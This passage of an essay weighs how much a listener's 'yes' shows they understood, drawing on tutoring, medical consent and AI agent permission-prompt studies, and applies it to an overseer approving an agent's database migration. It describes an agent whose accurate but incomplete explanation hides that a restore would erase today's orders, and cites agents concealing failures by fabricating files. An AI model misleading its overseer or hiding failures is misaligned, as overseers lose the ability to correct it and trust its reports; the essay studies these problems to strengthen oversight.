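In the invented example of the statistics students, 95 of every 100 who understood said yes, and so did 80 of every 100 who didn't. A yes therefore raised the tutor's confidence from 50% to only 54%. We can try the same calculation with real rates from published studies, but those studies weren't designed to measure likelihood ratios, so each calculation needs an assumption to fill a gap in the data. The results are illustrations, and a different assumption can change them substantially.

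### Tutoring, AI explanations and agents

To apply the calculation to Person and colleagues' tutoring sessions, assume that A students understood whatever the tutor had explained, and that students with a C− or D did not. The A students said yes to 46% of comprehension-gauging questions and the weakest students to 52%, so

$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid U)}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not } U)} = \frac{0.46}{0.52} \approx 0.88$$

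Even odds of 1 to 1 become 0.88 to 1, which is a probability of 0.88/1.88, or about 47%. Taken literally, this makes a yes faint evidence that the student is lost, but grades are only a rough measure of whether a student is following at a given moment. The sample is also small. Only four students finished the course with an A and four with a C− or D, so one or two unusual students could have pushed the ratio above 1. These figures therefore give a tutor no good reason to become more or less confident that a student understands when the student says yes.

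The ratio is higher for the AI explanations in Baer and colleagues' experiment. Of the people who saw fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 37% of those who saw the worst ones. If everyone in the first group understood the AI and nobody in the second did, the ratio is 0.59/0.37, or about 1.6, and a yes raises a 50% estimate of comprehension to about 61%.

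This ratio compares two conditions, not people who understood with people who didn't. In the first group, only 23 of 51 people predicted the AI well. If the other 28 claimed to understand it 37% of the time, like the people with the worst explanations, they would account for about 10 of the group's 30 claims. That leaves about 20 claims among the 23 good predictors, a rate of about 86%. The ratio would then rise to 0.86/0.37, or 2.3, and a yes would raise a 50% estimate of comprehension to 70%. But a correct explanation may also reassure people who can't use it. If half of the 28 claimed to understand, the ratio would be only about 1.4.

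With agents, the aim is usually to estimate whether a command is safe, not whether the overseer understands it. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use, where nearly all commands are presumably harmless. Its paid testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If the two groups would behave alike, a safe command is about 1.12 times as likely to be approved as a dangerous one (0.97/0.864). A person's approval should then raise someone's confidence that a command is safe from 95% (odds of 19 to 1) to about 95.5%.

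The two groups may well differ, since the users were working on their own projects and the testers were not. Approval can also become even weaker evidence after 50 or more prompts, when the testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands, which lowers the ratio to 1.02.

### Upper limits from hospitals and police stations

Most medical and legal studies report how many people claimed to understand and how many did, but not how many did both. The two totals are still enough to set an upper limit:

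$$P(U \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{P(U \text{ and yes})}{P(\text{yes})} \le \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{yes})}$$

In Cooke and Philip's study, 89 of 100 young offenders claimed to understand the police caution fully, but only 11 did. A yes would be the strongest evidence of comprehension if all 11 had said yes. Even then, an offender who said yes would have had an 11 in 89 chance of fully understanding, or 12.4%, compared with 11% before he answered. The other 78 yeses would have come from the 89 offenders who didn't fully understand, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 divided by 78/89, or about 1.14.

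Reuters' *Patients may need better info when leaving hospitals* (2013) describes a study of nearly 400 older patients at an American medical centre. Of these, 96% said they knew why they had been in hospital, but only about 60% could accurately describe their diagnosis. A yes could therefore raise a doctor's estimate of the chance that a patient can describe their diagnosis from about 60% to about 62.5% at most.

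How far a yes can move the estimate depends on how much understanding is required. According to I.M. Matters (2013), a publication of the American College of Physicians, only 8.2% of the patients showed no understanding. If a rough idea is enough, about 92% of them understood, and a yes could as much as double the odds of understanding, raising the estimate to about 96%. But the doctor had little doubt to begin with. The researchers concluded that asking patients whether they understand doesn't seem to be a good way to find out.

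The emergency patients and carers in *Patient Comprehension of Emergency Department Care and Instructions* (2009) noticed only 20% of the gaps in their comprehension, so they could have honestly said yes in the other 80% of cases. Even if everyone who understood said yes, a yes would be only 1/0.80, or 1.25, times as likely from someone who understood as from someone who didn't. If answers are honest, a yes can therefore raise a 50% estimate of comprehension to about 56% at most. Patients who notice a problem and hide it bring that 1.25 ratio closer to 1.

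Since a yes changes so little, most of the final estimate has to come from what the questioner knew beforehand. Hvidt, Madsen and colleagues (2013), in *Impaired comprehension of diagnostic procedures and medication instructions*, surveyed 102 patients leaving a Danish hospital unit. Older and younger patients claimed to understand about equally often, between 88% and 100% of the time depending on the topic. But 78% of the younger patients correctly recalled their medication instructions, compared with 54% of those aged 65 or over. Even if only 88% claimed to understand these instructions, a nurse who hears a yes should be at most 62% confident that an older patient understood them and at most 89% confident that a younger one did.

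Ratings on a scale can carry more information than a yes. In *Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues, 2026), 275 Romanian adults read a consent scenario for a diagnostic procedure, answered eight questions about it and rated their own comprehension from 1 to 5. Their ratings and scores correlated at .35. If both followed bell curves, a person with an above-average rating would have about a 61% chance of an above-average score, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6. But the average rating was 4.22, so most of these people would presumably have answered yes to a yes/no question, which would have hidden the useful differences between them.

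Whether people would sign the form was even less informative. People who said they would sign scored about the same as those who said they would refuse or that it depended on the situation.

### Why a no carries more

In the invented example, 5 of every 100 students who understand say no, and so do 20 of every 100 who don't. A no is therefore four times as likely from a student who is lost, and it lowers the tutor's confidence that the student understands from 50% to 20%. A yes raises it by only four points. When almost everyone says yes, the yes rates for both groups are close to 100%, so their ratio must be close to 1. The no rates are both small, but one can still be several times the other. However, the tutor will hear about seven yeses for every no, so she seldom gets the more useful answer.

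Anthropic's figures show the same asymmetry. Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and users refuse 3% of all prompts, so a refusal has a ratio of about 4.5 in favour of danger. A refusal should therefore raise an estimated 5% chance of danger to about 19%. The ratio is sensitive to the 3% figure. With the company's earlier approval rate of 93%, users refuse 7% of prompts, and the ratio falls to 1.9.

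Hossain and colleagues' experiment provides better figures because the same volunteers judged both permitted and forbidden requests from an agent, so the comparison doesn't rely on different groups. In the table, the ratio for an approval compares permitted requests with forbidden ones, and the ratio for a refusal compares them in the reverse order.

| What the prompt showed | Ratio for an approval | Ratio for a refusal |
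|---|---|---|
| A short description | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| The exact details of the action | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Those details, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 3.5 | 5.3 |

A refusal was stronger evidence than an approval in every group, though the gap narrowed as the prompts improved. With the best prompt, an approval would raise the probability that a request was permitted from 50% to 78%, which makes it useful evidence. The likelihood ratios for refusals are less certain than those for approvals, because each group refused only 10 to 17 permitted requests.

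In the Memphis tutoring study, students who more often said they didn't understand got higher exam scores. A tutor who hears "no, I'm lost" should therefore think it less likely that the student understands main effects, but perhaps a little more likely that she is a good student.

### Ten yeses from one listener

Suppose a tutor explains an idea in ten steps, asks "Okay?" after each, and hears ten yeses. If the answers were independent, she could raise the ratio 95/80 to the tenth power and get about 5.6, which would move a 50% estimate of comprehension to 85%. But answers from the same student share causes. A student who says yes out of habit or politeness at the first step will probably do the same at the tenth, and one who has misread the first diagram may sincerely say yes to every step that builds on it.

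A simple model shows how much this matters. Half of all students say yes whatever happens. The other half are selective, and say yes 90% of the time when they understand the idea and 60% of the time when they don't. Averaged over all students, the yes rates are 95% and 80%, exactly as before. But the ratio for n yeses in a row is now

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9^{\,n}}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6^{\,n}}$$

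Starting from even odds, the tutor's confidence should be:

| Yeses in a row | If the answers were independent | With the two kinds of student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 70% | 60% |
| 10 | 85% | 57% |
| 20 | 97% | 53% |

After about five yeses, further ones lower the tutor's confidence that the student understands. A selective student who understood the idea would probably have said no at least once in 20 questions, so 20 yeses in a row suggest that the student always says yes. A yes from such a student has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it carries no information about comprehension.

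By contrast, a student who has said no even once must be selective. When the lesson moves on to a new idea, a single yes from her has a ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the tutor's estimate that she understands from 50% to 60%. Ten yeses from a student the tutor knows nothing about would raise it by less.

Real listeners don't fall into such clear groups, and the point where confidence peaks depends on the invented numbers. But the fall in refusals over a session in Anthropic's test suggests that one person's approvals depend on one another. Asking ten different people would keep one person's habits from affecting every answer, but the explanation could still mislead all ten in the same way.

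### What makes a yes more informative

The ratio rises when listeners who don't understand become less likely to say yes, as long as those who do understand keep saying it.

The best evidence is for asking about something specific. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, better prompts doubled the ratio for an approval, although those prompts added information as well as making the question clearer. Tănase and colleagues found that people's ratings of how well they understood the scenario tracked their scores, but ratings of their understanding of medical terminology in general did not (a correlation of .06).

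Specific questions can also reveal doubts that people wouldn't mention in answer to a general one. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, 76 people read the standard form for a genetic study. 5% rated their understanding of the study's purpose as poor, but 26% rated their understanding of how to withdraw as poor. A single answer to "Do you understand the form?" wouldn't have shown this difference. These ratings don't show whether the people with doubts were the ones who had misunderstood, so they are weaker evidence than the approvals.

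A yes should also raise the estimate more when it is easy to say no, but this is mostly inference. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* cites research in which 40% of the clinical research participants interviewed did not feel able to ask questions. It also cites interviews with 18 research staff, which indicated that lead investigators tend to approach people who don't ask too many questions. If so, some trials select for people whose yes is least informative. To measure the effect, researchers would have to vary how awkward it is to say no and then test everyone's comprehension.

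How much it would help to make it easy to admit confusion depends on how many confused listeners know they are confused. In the invented example, 80 students say yes without understanding. Suppose 30 of them know they don't understand and would all say so if it were easy. Making it easy would then raise the ratio from 95/80, or about 1.2, to 95/50, or 1.9. If only 10 know, the ratio would rise to 1.4. The smaller improvement is probably more realistic, since the emergency patients noticed only a fifth of their difficulties.

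Relevant background probably helps too, since the better physics students in Chi and Bassok's study monitored their own comprehension more accurately. In Baer and colleagues' study, when the explanations were correct, self-ratings tracked accuracy only among people who predicted the AI well (correlations of .21 to .33, against −.15 to .10 for the rest). This is only a hint, because both groups were small and the researchers divided people by the score they were trying to explain. It also concerns skill at the task rather than general education, which did not seem to make claims of understanding more reliable in *Examining patient comprehension of emergency department discharge instructions*.

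Person and colleagues advise being suspicious of students who rarely say they are lost, which implies that a yes is more credible from a student with a record of saying no. Applying this to a single yes is an inference, though the two-student model supports it. Similarly, Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans, so their approval of a plan is presumably stronger evidence than their approval of a command.

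A student's record of sometimes saying no makes her yes stronger evidence only if she tends to say no when she doesn't understand. If she says no every third time the tutor asks whether she understands, regardless of whether she does, her answers are no more informative than those of a student who always says yes. The tutor can find out whether her answers match her comprehension only by testing her on some of the ideas she said she understood and some she said she didn't.

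## What should one ask instead of "Do you understand?"

To find out what the statistics student has understood, the tutor needs a question she would probably answer differently if she had misunderstood. The tutor could ask her to explain the idea, predict what will happen in a new case, apply it to a problem, choose between two readings of it, or find a mistake in a summary. The tutor could also invite questions in a way that makes them easier to ask.

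Researchers have mostly studied teach-back, in which patients say in their own words what they have heard, and the clinician explains again anything they got wrong or left out. In *Does that make sense?*, a talk at a bioethics conference, Coleman (2026) argued that relying on patients' own reports of understanding undermines the quality and safety of care.

### One explanation, seven questions

Suppose an AI agent manages the database of an online shop. At ten in the evening, it asks its overseer for permission to migrate the data to a new format. The nightly backup, a full copy of the data, won't finish until one in the morning. The agent explains that the migration takes eight hours, so it has to start now to finish before the shop gets busy at seven. If the migration fails, the agent will restore the last complete backup.

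That backup is from the night before, so restoring it would erase all of today's orders. But the overseer knows that a backup is running, and assumes that it will protect today's orders too. The agent could ask her any of these questions:

| Kind of question | What the agent asks | Answer from a confused overseer | Answer from one who understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-seeking | Does my reason for not waiting make sense? | Yes. | Yes. |
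| Inviting questions | What questions do you have? | Will the website be slow tonight? | Can we save today's orders first? |
| Teach-back | I may not have explained the risk clearly. How would you describe it to your manager? | If it fails, we restore the backup, so we're covered. | If it fails, we go back to last night's copy and lose today's orders. |
| Prediction | Someone ordered a lamp at noon today. If the migration fails and I restore the database, what will it show for that order? | The order, marked as paid. | Nothing. |
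| Application | What, if anything, should I save separately before I start? | Nothing, the backup has it all. | Every order since last night's backup. |
| Choice | Would a restore take us back to last night or to ten o'clock tonight? | Tonight. | Last night. |
| Planted error | One of these three statements about the plan is wrong. Which one? | She picks a true statement. | She picks the one saying that a restore would keep today's orders. |

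Both overseers answer yes to "Do you understand?" The confused one is being honest, because every sentence of the explanation made sense to her.

Her answer to the teach-back request is more useful, but the agent could easily misjudge it. "We restore the backup" is correct, and the mistake shows only in "so we're covered", which a less talkative overseer might have left out. The agent should therefore ask which backup she means.

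She can't answer the prediction question by repeating the explanation, because the agent never mentioned orders. She also has to supply the content herself when asked "What will it show?", whereas she could easily have said yes to "Will the order still be there?" But the question tests only one point, and an overseer who knows that the lamp order would vanish may still not understand why the migration can't wait until one o'clock. Whether any of these checks is worth her time depends on what is at stake.

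### How each question can fail

A patient can pass a teach-back and still go home with the wrong plan. For *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, Egenberg, Lie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experienced teachers of clinical communication. One, a doctor, had asked a patient with diabetes to add metformin to the drug he was already taking. Three months later his blood sugar was still high, because he thought metformin replaced the old drug. The doctor believed teach-back could have prevented this. It might have, but the patient could also have accurately said "I take metformin twice a day" without revealing the mistake. Asking "Which tablets will you take tomorrow morning?" would have been more likely to reveal it.

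Prediction questions take more preparation, because the questioner needs a new case and its right answer. People can also answer them correctly without understanding, as may have happened in Baer and colleagues' experiment with those who predicted the AI well but named the wrong pattern. Also asking for a reason would catch some of these people, though it would fail some who follow a rule correctly but can't describe it.

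Application questions come closest to what the listener will have to do, so they tend to take longest. Because they also require other skills, a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the explanation failed. For example, a student who understands why small samples vary may still get the arithmetic of an opinion poll wrong.

A choice between two readings takes seconds to answer, but people can guess. How informative it is depends mostly on the wrong option. Let m be the share of confused listeners who hold the misreading on offer and therefore choose it, and suppose that the rest guess. A confused listener then chooses correctly with probability (1 − m)/2. If 95% of those who understand choose correctly, the likelihood ratio for a correct choice is

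$$\frac{0.95}{(1-m)/2} = \frac{1.9}{1-m}$$

If nobody holds the misreading, the likelihood ratio is 1.9, and a correct choice raises a 50% estimate of comprehension to about 66%. If 60% of confused listeners hold it, the ratio is about 4.8, and the estimate rises to 83%. The questioner therefore has to know which mistakes people make, and the tutors in Jeong and colleagues' study rarely did. A sensible solution is to ask the first few listeners an open question and use their wrong answers as options for later listeners.

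A planted error tests whether listeners can use an idea to judge what someone else says, as the statistics student would have to with a newspaper's league table. But people often let mistakes pass. Clark accepted the wrong tea, and Glenberg's readers missed contradictions even when they were looking for them. The questioner should therefore say that there is an error, so that pointing it out isn't rude, and correct it afterwards in case the listener remembers it as true. Finding the error and explaining what is wrong is strong evidence of understanding, but missing it is only moderate evidence of confusion.

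The easiest alternative is "What questions do you have?" It presumes that the listener has questions, so a listener who asks one is doing what the speaker expects. One teacher interviewed by Egenberg and colleagues said that "Any questions?", asked with a rising tone, tells patients that the clinician has finished and hopes for none. Others suggested pausing, or giving patients a list of common questions before the appointment. These are the opinions of experts who were recruited through one another's recommendations, and they don't show how much the new wording helps.

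Heritage and colleagues tested a similar change in 2007. Family doctors asked some patients whether there was "something else" they wanted to address, and others whether there was "anything else". Among patients who came with more than one concern, about 90% said yes to "something" and 53% to "anything". However, these patients knew what else they wanted to discuss, whereas the confused overseer in the example would ask about the website's speed.

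### Does teach-back work?

Teach-back is meant to reveal misunderstandings and correct them. Most trials measure what patients know afterwards, so they provide more evidence about how well it corrects misunderstandings than about how many misunderstandings clinicians notice.

In *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020) studied 483 patients leaving an emergency department in Delft, the Netherlands. The first 239 had the usual conversation with a doctor. The next 244 also had this conversation, and then a nurse asked them to restate their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and reasons to come back. The nurse repeated whatever they had missed. A researcher questioned everyone about the same four topics straight afterwards and again by telephone two to four days later.

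Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. Three of these trials, by Yin and colleagues (2008), Li and colleagues (2020) and Carroll and colleagues (2024), concerned liquid medicines for children. The main results from Delft and from these three trials were:

| Study | What the researchers measured | With teach-back | Usual care |
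|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and colleagues | Patients with a gap in at least one topic, at discharge | 11.9% | 49.0% |
| Mahajan and colleagues | The same, two to four days later | 34.1% | 53.1% |
| Yin and colleagues | Parents who gave a daily medicine in the wrong dose | 5.4% | 47.8% |
| Carroll and colleagues | Parents who made any dosing error at home | 30.4% | 54.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Parents who knew a safe dose two to three days later | 71% | 45% |

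These differences are large, but teach-back may not fully explain them. The parents in the three trials also got some combination of plainer language, simpler instructions, pictures, demonstrations and dosing syringes. Li and colleagues could reach only 35 of the 66 people in the teach-back group, compared with 62 of the 83 others, so the parents who remembered least may be missing from the results.

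The Delft study tested teach-back without such extras, but did not assign patients at random. Patients in the second group had also just rehearsed the answers to the researcher's questions, which probably explains part of their advantage at discharge. The difference between the groups fell from 0.77 standard deviations at discharge to 0.49 a few days later. That is still a useful benefit from a conversation that averaged 1 minute 39 seconds, about half as long as the doctor's explanation.

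Teach-back checks only what someone has explained. In Delft, doctors told just 63% of patients which symptoms meant they should return, and the researchers didn't ask the others about those symptoms. A patient could therefore accurately repeat everything she had heard and still not know when to return.

The trial that came closest to isolating the effect of teach-back with parents found no clear benefit. Chen and colleagues (2018) used pictures to show 85 people caring for young children how much fluoride toothpaste to use, and used teach-back with about half of them. The teach-back group came slightly closer to the right amount, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .40). Perhaps the pictures left little to correct, since everyone saw them and the amounts people used improved afterward. The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. In an Iranian trial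 with 60 children with diabetes and their mothers, the teach-back group scored about 25 points higher on a self-care questionnaire than the group given routine education, but not clearly higher than the group given multimedia lessons.

Reviews differ on how well teach-back works. *Teach-back*, a systematic review from 2020, reported that teach-back was effective in 95% of studies. Şenol and colleagues describe a more recent meta-analysis of trials with adults that found no consistent effect on knowledge but some improvement in confidence and some health behaviours. The 2020 review included studies with weaker designs and mostly compared teach-back with general education, and most of its studies tested learning immediately. Şenol and colleagues judged none of the 14 results they assessed from the trials with parents to be at low risk of bias.

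Evidence that teach-back improves later health is promising but thin. In a meta-analysis of three studies, patients who received teach-back had 45% lower odds of returning to hospital within 30 days of discharge, but the studies had a high risk of selection bias. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, a 2026 review, found the most consistent benefits in patients' self-care, with some improvements lasting from a week to three months.

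*The impact of teach-back on comprehension of discharge instructions and satisfaction* (Griffey, Shin and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial in emergency patients with limited health literacy. Those who got teach-back understood their medication, self-care and follow-up instructions better than those who got standard instructions, but didn't rate their own comprehension higher. A hospital that evaluated teach-back by asking patients whether they understood would have missed this improvement.

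Clinicians may also think they are checking understanding when they aren't. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a study in which medical residents believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. Some had presumably been counting "Does that make sense?" as a check.

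### Asking after a delay

A tutor who has no time to test every idea can still help students judge their own understanding more accurately. Delayed summaries helped Thiede and Anderson's readers do this, and keywords can too. Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003) had one group of readers write five keywords for each text immediately after reading it, another do so only after reading all the texts, and a third write none. Everyone then rated how well they had understood each text and took a test. The average correlation between ratings and scores was .38 with no keywords, .52 with immediate keywords and .70 with delayed ones.

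If these correlations are gammas, readers who wrote no keywords picked the text they understood better in about 69% of pairs, and readers who wrote keywords after a delay did so in about 85%. The delayed-keyword readers also chose more suitable texts to reread and did better on a later test.

In the statistics lesson, the tutor could cover three or four ideas, have the student write a few keywords for each from memory, and then ask which idea she understands least. Her answer is still a claim about her own understanding, but a more informative one. She also has to compare the ideas, so she can't just say yes to all of them.

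Work that students produce after a delay can help teachers too, though less than one might hope. In a Dutch experiment, students read six short texts and then filled in cause-and-effect diagrams from memory. Twenty-one secondary school teachers each predicted how 15 students would do on questions about the texts. For some students they saw only the name, for others only the diagrams, and for the rest both.

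Seeing a named student's diagram did not make teachers' predictions significantly more accurate than seeing the name alone, but it did help them choose which texts the student should reread. One reason the diagrams didn't help more is that teachers often misjudged them. In the 89 cases where teachers said aloud which boxes or how many boxes a student had filled in correctly, and researchers could check, the teachers were right in only 38. One student had written that music helps people concentrate, and the teacher called this correct, though the text didn't mention concentration.

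Teachers did worst with anonymous diagrams, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because those diagrams came from students in another study. Without names, the teachers guessed what the students were like, deciding for instance that one must be "highly intelligent". But in earlier work by Oudman and colleagues, primary school teachers judged children's understanding of decimals more accurately when they couldn't see whose work it was. An answer about decimals is plainly right or wrong, so a teacher's impression of the child has less influence on the judgment.

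Even a good question isn't enough if the tutor reads the answer too generously. Before asking, the tutor should decide what would count as a wrong answer. For the question about the two schools, that might be any answer that gives school size no role, however sensible it sounds.

### Can listeners just repeat the words?

A listener with a good memory can repeat an explanation without understanding it. Asking her to use her own words helps only a little, because she can swap in synonyms. The usual remedy is to ask about a case that the explanation didn't mention. A tutor who used schools to explain sampling can ask about hospitals. If the student might just replace "school" with "hospital", the tutor can ask about a footballer who scores in each of his first two matches.

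The further the new case is from the explanation, the harder it is to fake an answer, but the more often someone who did understand will fail. A student may understand the point about schools and still not recognise two matches as a small sample. The best case is usually one that the listener will soon have to deal with. The overseer needs to know what will happen to today's orders, but not how databases work in general.

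A listener can also answer correctly from prior knowledge, as some of the Canadian offenders probably did. To check whether the explanation worked, the questioner can ask a similar question before explaining.

### Does testing insult people?

Patients can dislike teach-back, in which they explain in their own words what they were told. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions*, a 2025 review, covered seven studies of teach-back in emergency departments. It reports better comprehension but lower patient satisfaction, and in one study patients found the method "condescending". However, Griffey and colleagues' randomised trial found no change in satisfaction. Clinicians can find teach-back awkward too. In *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice*, a 2026 interview study, hospital staff described feeling insecure when the method seemed unnatural.

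Clinicians usually present teach-back as a check on their own explanation. A teacher in Egenberg and colleagues' study suggested saying, "I wonder what you will tell your loved one when you go home." This gives the patient a reason to restate the information other than proving that he listened. He also can't answer it with a polite "it's fine", as he could if the clinician apologized for a bad explanation.

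The reassurance has to be sincere. If the patient gets something wrong, the clinician should explain it differently, because repeating the same sentence more slowly suggests that the patient was at fault. Mahajan and colleagues had nurses do the teach-back because they thought patients would be less embarrassed in front of a nurse than a doctor. A tutor can't always bring in someone else, but she can say at the start that she tests everyone, as Person and colleagues recommend. None of these studies compared ways of introducing the check, so the advice about wording rests on experience and on what researchers know about face.

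Another complaint is that checking takes too long. AHRQ's *Tool*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, accepts that teach-back may be slower while clinicians are learning it, but argues that misunderstandings take up more time later. A misunderstanding left the patient who stopped taking his first diabetes drug poorly treated for three months.

### What about people who can't explain what they know?

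The boy who used "isosceles" correctly in an argument but couldn't define it would have failed a teach-back. A patient speaking a second language, or someone with an intellectual disability, might also fail one despite having understood. A questioner who accepts only fluent explanations will spend time correcting such people, and may wrongly conclude that they can't make their own decisions.

One should vary the form of the test. In Carroll and colleagues' trial, parents explained the instructions and showed how they would measure the dose. Clinicians call this demonstration "show-back". A parent who draws the right amount into a syringe has demonstrated what matters most, even if he can't say how many millilitres it was. The statistics student could sketch how spread out the averages of small and large samples would be, and the overseer could point to the backup that the agent would restore.

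Listeners sometimes do badly on a comprehension test because they can't remember what they heard, as seems to have happened to many of the people who heard the police cautions in Eastwood and Snook's study. If listeners will be able to look the information up later, they should have it in front of them during the test. Suspects usually have to manage without the text, so a test from memory is fair for them.

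When a student does well on one test and badly on another, the difference can help the tutor identify the problem. A student who chooses the right school but can't say why may have guessed, or may understand more than she can express, and a second case will help the tutor tell which. A student who states the rule perfectly but then praises the tiny school's teaching needs practice applying the rule, and would probably gain little from hearing the same explanation again.

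## How much weight should an AI give its overseer's assent?

Suppose the overseer of the online shop hears why the database migration has to start at ten o'clock and says, "Yes, go ahead." Her answer is both evidence of what she understood and permission to act.

An overseer's assent deserves little weight as evidence that she understood the plan, because she would probably have agreed even if she had misunderstood it. But her assent can still give the AI full permission to proceed. A company director who signs a contract without reading it has usually committed the company. Conversely, a junior programmer may understand a migration perfectly but have no authority to approve it.

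Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, similarly distinguished two senses of informed consent in medicine. In the first, it is a person's own free and informed authorisation of a treatment. In the second, it is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or court. They imagine a 19-year-old, Carol, who decides after careful thought to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where people can't consent to surgery until they are 21. Carol has consented in the first sense but not the second. An overseer who clicks "approve" without following the request may have consented only in the second sense.

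### Why a no doesn't need understanding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. There is no time to convince him, and without the operation he will be moderately disabled. Under present medical practice, doctors still may not strap him to the bed and operate. Some philosophers have defended forced treatment in somewhat similar cases, arguing that a refusal based on a mistake isn't what the patient rationally wants.

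The patient's refusal counts partly because it concerns his own body. That reason doesn't apply to a shop's database, but an overseer's refusal still binds, because people appoint overseers so that someone can stop an agent when it is wrong. An agent that is wrong may well think the overseer is confused. If her refusal counted only when the agent judged it well informed, the agent would be overseeing itself.

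A refusal can still be a harmful mistake, and the agent should tell her if it thinks she is making one. Stopping can also do damage, so if she says "stop" halfway through the migration, the agent may need to explain which way of stopping will keep the data intact.

### Does permission require understanding?

On Faden and Beauchamp's demanding account, patients give informed consent only if they intentionally authorise a treatment, with substantial understanding and without others substantially controlling them. To authorise a treatment, a patient must give the doctor the authority to proceed and take on some responsibility for what follows, and she must understand that she is doing so. Faden and Beauchamp compare patients who merely submit to a doctor's orders with a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal but doesn't permit it.

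The migration shows why this view is appealing. The agent is about to carry out a plan that could lose today's orders, and the overseer is approving it because she thinks that can't happen.

Taken strictly, though, the view would invalidate much of the consent that most people accept, because many trial participants misunderstand basic facts about their trials. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, describe a panel of experts who agreed on the facts people must understand to validly consent to biobank research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants didn't understand all of these facts, even after reviewing them and retaking the test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who didn't understand them.

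The experts may have been too lenient. But Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, argues that full comprehension is a goal rather than a minimum requirement, and that enforcing it would end many otherwise ethical studies.

Millum and Bromwich make a more direct argument with two cases. In the first, a researcher knows of two risks from a drug, discloses both, and adds that there may be others nobody knows about. In the second, she says the same things but is hiding a third risk. The participant understands the same amount in both cases, yet his consent seems valid only in the first, so his lack of understanding can't be what invalidates it in the second. They conclude that the researcher is at fault because she illegitimately controls his decision by withholding something he would expect to hear.

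In their view, the person consenting has to understand only that someone is asking for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the consent is for. The person asking has to disclose anything she knows that she has reason to think is relevant and believes the other person would reasonably expect to hear.

This puts the fault in the migration case on the agent. The overseer knows she is approving a migration, but the agent told her only that it would restore "the last complete backup". It didn't tell her that a restore would erase today's orders, though it had that information and the loss obviously matters to her. The agent's wording is accurate, but Millum and Bromwich hold that the person asking must also put the information in a form that the listener is likely to understand. Giving an explanation doesn't excuse an agent whose explanations regularly mislead people.

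Theories of consent don't fit overseers perfectly, because patients mostly take risks with their own bodies, while overseers often approve actions that affect other people. If the migration fails, the customer who ordered a lamp at noon loses his order, though he never agreed to the risk. So even if the overseer can validly give permission without understanding, there is more reason than with a patient to make sure she understands.

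### Can trust replace understanding?

People often approve expert work they can't follow. A homeowner, for example, lets an electrician rewire the house without understanding the circuit diagram. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make all her medical decisions, in which case she would need to understand the arrangement but not every treatment.

Bioethicists usually disapprove of such general permission, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but an arrangement that the patient can end at any time is easier to accept. The encyclopedia also describes the view that consent remains valid if patients know they understand poorly and withhold judgement. This helps to distinguish two overseers who would both fail a test on the migration. One knows that she doesn't understand databases, and approves the plan because a colleague she trusts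 has examined it. The other believes, without realising she is wrong, that tonight's backup will save the orders.

Something has to justify the trust. A homeowner can trust an electrician partly because the electrician has a licence and can be sued. With an AI agent, the main evidence is often that nothing has gone wrong so far, which may not tell us much. Even if every command carried the same independent risk, an agent that has run fifty commands without causing harm could still have a 5.8% chance of causing harm on each one, since an agent with that risk would get through fifty commands safely about one time in twenty.

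The record is also only as reliable as the people who checked it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. If nobody looked closely at the first fifty commands, the lack of complaints is a weak reason to approve the next one. The overseer has better reason to trust the agent when someone competent has examined its work and will answer for it, but then the overseer's approval depends on that person's understanding.

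### Does approval need reasons on record?

In the October position paper *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) argues that approval should rest on reasons people can retrieve and check. He writes that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. The failure is to approve something whose grounds nobody could retrieve. He defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have been given whatever the request contained, which means it has a likelihood ratio of 1.

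Lumbroso wants every consequential choice to come with the condition that would have reversed it. For the migration, the agent could record that it considered waiting until the backup finishes at one, but chose to start now because the work takes eight hours and the shop gets busy at seven. It would also record how confident it is, and that it would wait if the shop didn't get busy until noon.

A second reader can test this record by using it to predict what the agent would do if the busy period started at noon. The same model then does the original task afresh, with only that detail changed. If it still proposes starting at ten, the stated reason may not have been the real one, though the record may also have left something out, or the model may behave inconsistently.

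Lumbroso uses criminal sentencing in Virginia to show what can happen without recorded reasons. Judges saw a ticked box when a defendant's risk score recommended an alternative to prison, and they could often follow or ignore the recommendation without explaining why. An econometric study later found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. Because judges hadn't been required to record their reasons, the disparity showed up only in the statistics. Lumbroso acknowledges that the study doesn't show whether requiring reasons would have reduced it.

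An agent can also write down a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its choice. Lumbroso designed his test to catch this, but he hasn't yet run it. Records can also become a formality. In an audit of ten clauses meant to specify what would reverse a decision, all ten gave the cost of reversing it instead.

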